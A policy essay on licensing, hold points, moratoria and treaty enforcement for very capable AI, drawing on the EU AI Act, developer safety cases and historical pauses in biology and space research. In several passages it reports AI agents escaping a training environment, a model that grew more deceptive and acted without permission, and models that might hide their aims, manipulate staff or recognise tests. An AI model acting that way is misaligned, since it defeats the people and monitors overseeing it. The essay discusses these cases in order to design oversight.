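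*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) combines several triggers. It describes a scenario in which the US government has taken over AGI development. Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of abilities, and whenever "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better methods) had grown by a set factor. In the companies' safety frameworks at the time, that factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, these factors produce a new round of tests about every three and a half, seven and nine months, respectively. The uncertainty in the table remains, since somebody still has to estimate how much the methods have improved. A federation could reasonably use a low computation threshold to decide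 which developers must notify it, and abilities and kinds of research to decide which of them need a full licence.

### What the EU can already do

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the sole power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, without a vote of the member states on each case. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training starts, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, and it can change the threshold. Officials will need to use these powers as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Negotiators agreed on $10^{25}$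 in December 2023, and if the compute needed fell threefold each year, the equivalent figure after four years would be almost as low as $10^{23}$, the level at which the Commission's guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

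These powers depend mostly on the developer putting a model on the European market. The Act exempts military and national security uses, models that serve only scientific research, and any research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Once a model is on the market, the developer's duties cover its whole life, which the Commission's guidelines count from the start of the main training run, so officials can ask what happened earlier. But a company that trained a very capable model and used it only for its own research might have very few obligations to the Commission. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shows how one developer reads its obligations, applies the company's process for systemic risks to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

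To prevent escapes like the one in July 2026, a federation would have to give its authority powers that apply from the start of training. The EU's institutions have not done this.

### The safety case

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The developer makes a claim, for example that agents in training cannot reach the internet. It then breaks the claim into smaller ones about the software, the network and the people on duty, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest part instead of arguing about whether the system seems safe.

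On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed extending this from deployment to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which they reward a model for finishing tasks. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, these documents would cover how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the test environment contains the model, and how monitors would notice if both failed. A colleague outside the training team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent report, which the team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run.

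Vetoes are cautious. If three reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of error, only one harmful run in 1,000 gets past all of them, but they also block 27% of good runs. These reviewers all work for the same company and read the same file, though, so they will often make the same mistake. They also lose money if the run doesn't happen. A central authority could keep the dissent report and the vetoes but assign them to people with no stake in the decision.

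OpenAI's proposal is narrower than its title suggests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and unexpected abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

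Hastings-Woodhouse would hold the project to a strict standard of proof, though she accepts that nobody may be able to meet it for systems much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. For very capable AI, this seems a better course for an authority than accepting weaker arguments for now. Developers can still write convincing safety cases for modest claims, such as that a particular model lacks the skill to break out of a particular network, and the authority could license the work that those claims support.

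The authority also has to decide who writes the standard. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an industry standards body by early 2027. Its members understand the systems, but they would also be the main applicants for permission.

### Reviewers inside the company

Independent reviewers can read documents, test the model remotely, or work in the developer's offices. Documents are quick to check, but the developer can easily make them look good. Remote testing shows what a model does but not what its developers noticed and did not report. Reviewers on site can read training records and talk to worried engineers, although they may come to think like the developer's staff.

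Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. This follows a pledge that he and Sam Altman made in September. Embedded evaluation is better than testing from outside, but evaluators in a voluntary arrangement can only advise. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Amodei now wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally. The law would also let authorities block the release or deployment of a model that poses unacceptable risks. Critics of his earlier essay worried that tighter rules would protect established companies from competition. Others think his law would be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar,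 a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

Inside a federation, the authority should rotate its evaluators between companies and let them take concerns directly to the people who can suspend a licence. An evaluator who has to go through the developer's management is in much the same position as the engineers who warned NASA's managers about the shuttle.

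### Where to put the hold points

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four kinds of checkpoint for each model. At each one, the technical team would need a new safety case and approval from a supermajority of the project's board. Reviewers know more about the model at later checkpoints but have fewer chances left to prevent an accident.

| Hold point | What reviewers can examine | What may already have gone wrong |
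|---|---|---|
| Before the main training run | The plan, the security and tests of smaller models | Nothing yet with this model |
| After the main run, before further training | The model in its raw form | Theft of the weights |
| Before staff use the model | The trained model and a record of its behaviour | An escape during training or testing |
| Before each new permission, such as internet access | Its record in more restricted use | Damage to the research it has helped with |

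The first hold point matters most for very capable AI, but reviewers have the weakest evidence there because everything they know comes from smaller models. A developer can improve that evidence by scaling up in small steps. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees and then to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also trained its frontier models without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape the training environment.

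If the authority refuses permission at a late hold point, it also has to decide what the developer may keep. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company still hoped to train the same base model again and use it in later products, according to thezvi. That is sensible for a flawed commercial model. But if a model might be hiding its aims, more training could teach it to hide them better, so the authority should treat the second attempt as a new application instead of a correction to the old one.

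These delays also give some idea of the burden that waiting puts on companies. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off its next main training run by at least six weeks and said that no incident had caused the delay. Monitoring at OpenAI added an estimated 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models. Companies can evidently survive holds of a few weeks, at least when they choose the dates themselves, but nobody has tried a hold of two years.

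Amodei's proposed law contains another type of hold point, which would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version. A fixed wait is useful because it slows AI development most when development is fastest. Suppose each generation of models builds the next. A 60-day wait would extend a generation that takes four months of work to about six months, an increase of half. It would triple the time for a generation that takes one month because AI does most of the work.

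| Wait between generations | Generations in two years at four months each | Generations in two years at one month each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 24 |
| 14 days | 5.4 | 16 |
| 60 days | 4 | 8 |
| 90 days | 3.4 | 6 |

With a 90-day wait, a fourfold increase in speed less than doubles the number of generations. The wait would slow development less than this in practice, because developers could keep working with their older models in the meantime. A wait alone also doesn't require anyone to find anything out, so the authority should combine it with tests the model must pass.

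### Incidents, suspension and withdrawal

A licence should require developers to report trouble well before they have to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a wide gap between the reporting and stopping thresholds, so that leaders hear about a growing ability while there is still time to discuss it. Urgent reports also need their own channel. In 1959 the US government set up a system for sending critical intelligence to the White House, and in its first year it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

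An hour may be too long for an AI system that acts much faster than people. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. Under OpenAI's September proposal, the pause would be automatic if nobody responded to a priority alert in time. It is much better for work to stop than to continue when nobody answers, since the people on duty may be asleep, confused or afraid of their manager.

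Somebody also has to be able to stop the work when no alarm has gone off. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once through a designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota has a similar system, a cord that any worker on the production line can pull. Staff might halt a run by mistake or to sabotage the project. If 1,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly stopping the run in a given month, there will be about one false halt a month. But a halt lasts longer than an hour only if someone more senior agrees, so false halts would waste less than 0.2% of the time. This largely avoids the pessimist's version of the unilateralist's curse, because one worried person can only delay the work, not end it.

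Suspension should last until the developer produces a new safety case and the authority votes to accept it. OpenAI's proposal also sensibly requires the company to start a plan for pausing every run that relies on a safety case if someone finds a new problem that may invalidate it, such as a security hole. Otherwise, three projects could go on using an argument that had already failed in a fourth.

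The authority should withdraw a licence when it no longer trusts the developer, for example because the developer hid an incident or falsified a test. It may also be right to withdraw one from an honest developer whose system turns out to be impossible to control. The licence should state in advance what happens to the weights if it is withdrawn. Deleting them is safest but destroys evidence that investigators may need, so the authority could keep an encrypted copy and divide the key among several members.

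### Three projects in five years

American rules on dangerous pathogens are the closest existing equivalent of a licence for a kind of research. In 2011 two laboratories revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause initially covered 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them.

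A review framework replaced the pause in December 2017. Funding agencies had to refer a proposal to a Department of Health and Human Services committee if they thought the experiment could be "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. The committee weighed the risks and benefits of each proposal it received. Only three projects reached it in about five years.

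Some of that may be innocent, because a three-year pause had probably led scientists to work on something else. But the trigger was weak, because it depended on a prediction of what an experiment would produce. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the framework gave agencies no adequate standard for making that prediction. The agency that wanted to fund the work also made the prediction. The framework didn't cover privately funded research.

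One project that the committee never saw had its own hold point. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. NIH decided that the work did not need the special review, but required EcoHealth to stop and report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result immediately, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH added that the viruses were too different from the one behind Covid-19 to have been its source. EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant had arrived about two years late, and NIH had not required anyone to read it before the work could continue. Long after the experiments, the government suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and barred it from federal money for five years in January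 2025.

Broader rules were due to start on 6 May 2025 and would have made scientists and their institutions screen their own work first. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, but the deadline passed in September without a new policy. The rules already in force had covered almost no research, and the pause stopped projects before anyone had properly defined which research it covered.

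An AI authority that licensed kinds of research could avoid some of this by classifying doubtful projects itself and inspecting a random sample of projects whose developers thought they needed no licence. It should also estimate in advance how many applications to expect. If it expects 20 a year and receives one, it should check whether the trigger is missing projects before concluding that developers are doing little research that needs a licence.

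### The Apollo quarantine

Hold points also fail when containment interferes with the project. In the 1960s scientists thought the Moon probably had no microbes, but they couldn't rule them out, and a harmful one might have spread across the Earth. NASA agreed to quarantine returning astronauts and their samples for three weeks and built a laboratory in Houston to do it. A committee from several government agencies oversaw the precautions.

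The quarantine was weakest at splashdown in the Pacific. When Apollo 11 came down on 24 July 1969, a diver opened the hatch, threw in isolation suits and closed it again. The crew put them on and climbed out into a raft. Moon dust had covered their clothes and equipment, and the air in the cabin mixed with the air outside before the quarantine had properly started. The committee had accepted that the hatch would be opened at sea. NASA could have lifted the capsule onto the ship with the crew inside, but a crane accident might have killed them. A redesign would also have threatened President Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon by the end of 1969.

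Suppose that lifting the capsule had a 1% chance of killing the three astronauts, which is 0.03 expected deaths. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969. On a simple count of lives, opening the hatch was the better choice only if it added less than

$$\frac{0.03}{3.6 \times 10^9} \approx \frac{1}{120\text{ billion}}$$

to the chance that a lunar microbe would kill everyone. Nobody could have justified a figure that low. The 1% is invented, but a figure ten times higher would hardly change the conclusion. NASA's engineers knew the three men and could picture the crane falling, while the danger to everybody else was remote and probably imaginary.

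The laboratory had problems too. In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, Degroot (2023) found that its containment repeatedly broke down and exposed two dozen workers to lunar material. The next crew to land wore masks and overalls on the raft instead of the isolation suits. The precautions had looked successful because the lunar material carried no life that could escape. NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14, when tests had found no sign of life.

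Very capable AI creates similar temptations. Training without internet access is slower, monitoring uses expensive computation, and a hold point may fall in the week before a rival's launch. These drawbacks are certain, and they affect the people making the decision. The authority can reduce the pressure by making the developer rehearse the whole containment plan before the main training run begins, including the awkward transfer from one secure place to the next. NASA settled on the open hatch when the landing date was already so close that any safer method meant a delay.

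## Forbidding research and halting work under way

When the central authority refuses a licence, it stops only one project. Other developers could still build much the same system, now or in a few years, unless the authority also restricts the chips, money and knowledge they would need. All of these restrictions have drawbacks, and none of them would stop every developer.

| What the authority stops | What this costs | How it leaks |
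|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | The benefits of better models, though existing ones keep working | Better methods get the same ability from smaller runs |
| The supply of new AI chips | Slower work in science and medicine that uses the same chips | Smugglers move chips, and developers keep the ones they have |
| Public funding | Universities lose research that outsiders could have checked | Companies pay for their own research |
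| Publication | Safety researchers and critics lose access too | People talk and change jobs |
| Particular lines of research | Useful work that depends on the same methods | A small team works unseen, or finds the idea in another country |

### Why ideas are harder to stop than machines

Forbidding research is harder than shutting down a frontier cluster, because ideas are easy to copy, nobody can confiscate them, and two groups that have never met may both think of the same one. A frontier cluster uses enough electricity for outsiders to notice, and inspectors can seal it or switch it off.

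Even a halt in publishing can reveal secret research. Time's *DOOMSDAY* recalls that in 1939 a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany wouldn't get it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American journals later stopped printing work on nuclear fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had disappeared, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

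But an authority that restricts only machines will not gain much time. Suppose it cuts the largest permitted training run to a tenth of its former size. If methods improve threefold each year, developers get back to the old level of ability in

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1$$

years. If a research ban slows this improvement to a tenth of its speed, they need 21 years. This is the best argument for the research restrictions in MIRI's agreement. It's also a fragile one, because a single breakthrough as large as the transformer, which brought a 7.2-fold saving, would use up 18 of the 21 years.

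A research ban also burdens scientists much more than a limit on training runs does. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines the methods behind frontier models to include network designs, training algorithms and ways of choosing data. Many of these methods also improve models that read X-rays. A scientist might have to abandon a promising question, keep quiet about an accidental discovery and perhaps report a colleague. The ban would also hinder alignment research, because a better understanding of how networks learn can make them cheaper to train. If the evidence of danger is secret, outsiders can't check whether the authority is right.

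The authority should therefore forbid specific experiments instead of whole subjects, publish the list of forbidden experiments, and leave people free to write theory and criticise the ban. Some dangerous ideas would get through, but inspectors have almost no chance of detecting ideas anyway, while they have a reasonable chance of finding an experiment.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists around the world once stopped some of their own research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg eventually dropped the experiment. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described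 a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard him asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and the academy asked Berg for help.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to join a voluntary pause on two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The first type might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, for example in bacteria. They asked only for care in experiments with other animal DNA. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or could prevent the molecules from spreading. An international meeting early the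 next year would review the question.

Scientists universally observed the seven-month pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to replace it with graded precautions. Three eminent biologists, James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, voted against the organisers' statement, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). Watson and Cohen had signed the call for a pause.

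The new principle was that containment should match the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes four levels of containment, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria and DNA carriers that grew poorly outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous organisms and those growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

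The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these proposals into detailed guidelines in 1976. For one class of weakened bacteria, no more than about one cell in 100 million was supposed to survive outside. A dense culture has roughly a billion cells per millilitre, so if 10 litres escaped, about

$$10^{13} \times 10^{-8} = 100{,}000$$

cells would survive. Even good containment therefore depended on keeping experiments small.

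### Why the pause held

The people who called for the pause were giving up their own experiments, which made them hard to dismiss. The field was also small and used to governing itself. Fredrickson, who ran NIH when it wrote the guidelines, describes a profession with shared aims and ethics in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the later rules. Berg adds in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that the participants wanted the science to continue and didn't want outsiders to write its rules.

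It helped that the pause was narrow and short, because it was already under strain. Some Europeans suspected the Americans of creating a "closed shop", in which the pioneers kept their lead while everybody else waited (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

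Commercial competition later tested the rules that replaced the pause. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, they kept working with the results for a while before destroying them. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded, avoided the restrictions on natural genes by building an artificial gene. This was legal and arguably safer, but it showed how quickly a well-funded team can find a way around a rule.

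By 2004 Berg accepted that the scientists who had seen no danger were right, since hundreds of millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. That doesn't make the pause a mistake, because nobody had those results in 1974 and waiting seven months for a better plan did little harm.

### What is different about AI

Biologists could end the pause at Asilomar because they agreed on a way to contain the work, which included using bacteria that die outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equivalent safeguard. Unlike a bacterium, an AI agent can also look for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

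AI researchers share fewer professional norms than biologists do, and they disagree widely about how large the danger is. Many work for companies that finance themselves, so no funding agency could discipline them as NIH disciplined biologists.

AI also involves far more money. Genentech's insulin project began with \$100,000 of venture capital, while frontier training is expected to have billion-dollar budgets from 2027, more than a thousand times as much even after inflation. Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well where economic interests and moral disagreements were strong. A voluntary pause in AI would probably fail unless the federation quickly added inspections and penalties.

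### Systems, chips and people already in place

Engineers regularly save a model's parameters during training, so they can resume a halted run from the last copy if the authority lets them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI, so a hospital wouldn't lose its software on the day a ban began. The developer couldn't freely improve that software, though, because the draft treaty treats any further training of an older model as regulated work. Models that anyone can download are a harder problem, and the authority has to assume that somebody will keep improving them.

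Leaving chips idle is expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about \$31,000, so a cluster of 100,000 costs about \$3.1 billion. If the chips last five years, each idle day wastes about \$1.7 million. The owners could recover much of this by running existing models, but inspectors would then have to distinguish running a model from training one. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant controls.

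Researchers who lose their jobs keep their knowledge, so paying them to do other work is worthwhile. Starting in 1994, the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow used American, European and Japanese money to pay former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Paying 5,000 AI researchers \$500,000 a year to work on safety, inspection or medicine would cost \$2.5 billion a year, less than the chips in that one cluster.

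People who obey a pause can also lose credit for their ideas. After Mertz gave up her experiment, Cohen and Boyer developed gene cloning with less alarming material and were legally recognised as the inventors. An authority could let researchers register a cryptographic fingerprint of a discovery. The fingerprint would not reveal the discovery, but researchers could later use it to prove they had made it.

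### How to end a moratorium

A moratorium can end on a set date, when developers pass a test, or when the members vote to lift it. A date is the simplest, but the halt then expires even if nobody has solved the problem that prompted it. In the draft treaty, for example, the agency's director-general may tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the 15-member Executive Council approves it. The council cannot vote unless two thirds of its members are present, so any six could let an emergency limit lapse by staying away.

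Ending the halt only when a system passes a test ties the decision to safety, but the test could be impossible to pass. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. For the limit of one in 8 million in the earlier example of a fixed ceiling, they would need about 24 million. Even that many would prove little if the AI recognised the trials as tests.

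The ban may also forbid the experiments that could satisfy the test for ending it. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist whom Fredrickson quotes, asked how anyone could establish the real danger of recombinant DNA without experimenting and taking some risk. European biologists therefore put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into recombinant molecules, under supervision, and measured how infectious they were. After two years of complicated work, they found that none was as infectious as the virus's own DNA. A moratorium on AI needs a similar exception, with funding, for research that could show when to end it.

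An annual vote on whether to renew a halt lets members consider unexpected evidence, but they may renew it out of habit. Inspectors' jobs depend on the halt, and most people who would have benefited from the technology never find out. Frequent votes also create more chances to lift the halt too early. If the chance of this is 1% at each annual vote, it rises to 26% over 30 years. That mistake could be permanent, whereas a mistaken renewal can be corrected at the next vote.

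These methods work better together. For very capable AI, the halt should continue until the members vote to lift it, but the rules should state what evidence would justify lifting it and when the members must next vote. For less dangerous research, the halt should expire unless somebody justifies keeping it. Biology went through a similar change in 1978, when NIH's revised guidelines suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

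### The case against a single veto

Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent seven fleets across the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He, some of them as far as East Africa. Jared Diamond, in his 1997 book *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, blames the end of the voyages on a power struggle between the court eunuchs, who ran the fleets, and their opponents. The opponents won, and China eventually dismantled its shipyards and banned oceangoing ships. Diamond argues that other countries have made equally bad decisions, but because China was united, a single decision stopped the fleets throughout the country. In divided Europe, Columbus could take his plan from one ruler to another, and he succeeded on his fifth try.

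Suppose every ruler has an 80% chance of turning down a good idea. With one ruler, the idea fails 80% of the time. With five who decide independently, it fails only

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

of the time.

Historians have good reasons to doubt the Chinese half of this story. Zheng He's fleets displayed Ming power and carried envoys and gifts along routes that merchants already knew, so ending the voyages didn't end a search for new lands. The voyages were also very expensive, and China had a dangerous northern border, where the Mongols captured an emperor in 1449. The dynasty had banned private overseas trade in the 1370s, before the voyages began. Smugglers defied the ban on a large scale, and the government partly lifted it in 1567. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China kept up with the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century. If he is right,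 a decision from the 1430s can hardly explain why China fell behind.

The Ming court could evidently end a huge state programme but could not stop thousands of private merchants from trading. Similarly, an AI authority could probably stop giant training runs but not the work of small research teams.

The economist Robin Hanson fears that a world authority would block useful technologies along with dangerous ones. He argues that governments make mistakes and tend to decay, but that a country with bad rules falls behind its rivals, and its people can copy those rivals or move there. Because a world authority would have no rivals, he worries that nobody could escape its rules or demonstrate what everyone was missing.

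The history of recombinant DNA research partly supports him. In late 1977 French officials approved an experiment with virus DNA at a lower level of containment than the American rules required. European biologists pointed out that they were already doing work that Americans were not allowed to do, and experts then agreed that such experiments were no more dangerous than handling the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules the next year. Under a single world authority, there would have been no French laboratory for comparison.

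But the Europeans also argued that stricter rules would put their biologists at a disadvantage. That would have been just as true if the experiments had been deadly, so competition weakens justified caution as well as excessive caution.

Five rulers who can each approve an idea alone give a good idea more chances, but they also give a fatal one more chances, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each independently has a 20% chance of mistakenly approving a fatal idea, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. That mistake is worse than missing a good voyage, which somebody could still make later, because nobody can undo an extinction. The treaty's drafters likewise insist that no one, anywhere, can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. To prevent such a mistake, the federation needs a veto that nobody can escape.

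Hanson could answer that a world authority might also be irreversible, especially if it could permanently suppress every rival. That is a reason to give the federation a veto over only a very short list of activities, whose worst results would be irreparable, and to leave all other technology to the member states. Countries that stay outside the federation offer the escape Hanson wants, but somebody might also build the forbidden system there. Each new member makes the ban more effective but also makes the authority's errors harder to escape, so the treaty should make it harder to add activities to the list as the federation grows.

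## Holding member states to the decision

Governments that vote for a ban on very capable AI still have a reason to break it. A member state that secretly continues development gets most of the income and military advantage, while every country shares the extra danger. Economists call this the free-rider problem, because the state benefits from other countries' restraint without holding back itself.

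Suppose 20 members share the danger from a secret project equally. If the project is worth more to one government than its own expected loss, but less than 20 times that loss, the government is tempted to go ahead even though the group as a whole would be worse off. An honest government can see that its neighbours face the same temptation, so it also has to worry that it is the only one obeying.

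### Ten players and a shared loss

Fear of a catastrophe might be enough to make member states keep their promises. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each student started with €31 and could spend up to €11 on poker chips for the group. Ten chips cost €0.10 each, and ten more cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution of their own, neither of which was binding.

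When players knew that the group needed exactly 150 chips, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one player bought far fewer chips than he or she had pledged. All ten groups succeeded when the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups bought only 77 chips on average, and nine out of ten were certain to suffer the loss. The tenth reduced the chance to 93% and also suffered it. Groups did about as badly when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

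The payoffs explain most of this. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135, the last player can spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid a €15 loss. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05. So a player who spends €1 on a chip gets back €0.20, although the chip is worth €2 to the group. Players still pledged almost 16 chips each on average, but then bought fewer than eight.

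In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They kept the average threshold at 150 chips and the loss at €15, but varied the range of possible thresholds.

| Chips the group needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
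|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 (the rest had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

(The top and bottom rows match the results from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups.) Their model predicts that full cooperation can last only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

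$$\frac{X}{k - b},$$

where $X$ is the loss, $k$ the price of an expensive chip and $b$ what each chip pays its buyer directly. Here that is $15/0.95$, or about 16 chips. The students' behaviour did change between a range of 10 and a range of 20.

### When nobody knows the dangerous level

The scale of training that would produce particularly dangerous AI abilities could fall anywhere in a very wide range. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows where, which is partly why they set their limit so low. On a simple reading of the experiments, a federation's members would announce an ambitious limit, promise to respect it and then do much less than they promised.

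The formula gives some reason for hope, though, because members can tolerate a wider range of possible thresholds when they have more to lose. For thresholds between 100 and 200, cooperation would have been stable if each player had stood to lose €95, about three times what they started with. A government that expected human extinction might consider its loss large enough to keep cooperating. Since uncertainty about the loss made little difference to the students, members may not have to agree on exactly how bad a catastrophe would be.

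But every student knew that a threshold existed, whereas a government may see only a 10% chance that any level of AI is catastrophic, and it will then act as if the loss were a tenth as large. The students also couldn't use what they saved to gain power over each other, and nobody could punish them for breaking a pledge. So the experiments are good evidence that fear alone can fail to keep a group cooperating, but they don't show how often governments would cheat on a rule about AI.

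Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that nature itself enforces an agreement when the threshold is clear and the loss from crossing it is big enough. A federation can't find out where the danger from AI begins, but it can partly imitate this enforcement by choosing a legal limit, such as $10^{24}$ FLOP, and attaching a penalty to crossing it, so that members know where the penalty begins. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that groups facing an uncertain threshold need enforcement, and cite the Montreal Protocol, which uses trade restrictions to protect the ozone layer. A penalty for secret AI development would work only if the authority had a good chance of detecting it.

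### What inspectors could check today

Because so few companies make advanced AI chips, a register could record every chip, with its owner and location, as it leaves the factory. Inspectors could then count the chips in every declared data centre, check them for tampering and install cameras. MIRI thinks such inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology if governments let the inspectors in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, rates protection for informants as highly feasible in less than a year. This protection would include guarantees of asylum and ways to report a violation even under intense state surveillance.

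Electricity use also helps to find the biggest sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines, but in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger evidence. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The other three are security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. The technical ones will probably not stop a determined state until engineers have made substantial progress on them.

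Even a complete register wouldn't tell the authority what the chips were computing. One solution is for data centres to log their work and for inspectors to run a random sample of it again on hardware that both sides trust. This could be very effective. If inspectors repeat 1% of the logged pieces of work, and a forbidden training run accounts for 500 of them, the chance of picking at least one is

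$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

The calculation assumes complete and honest logs, which is where the missing technology comes in.

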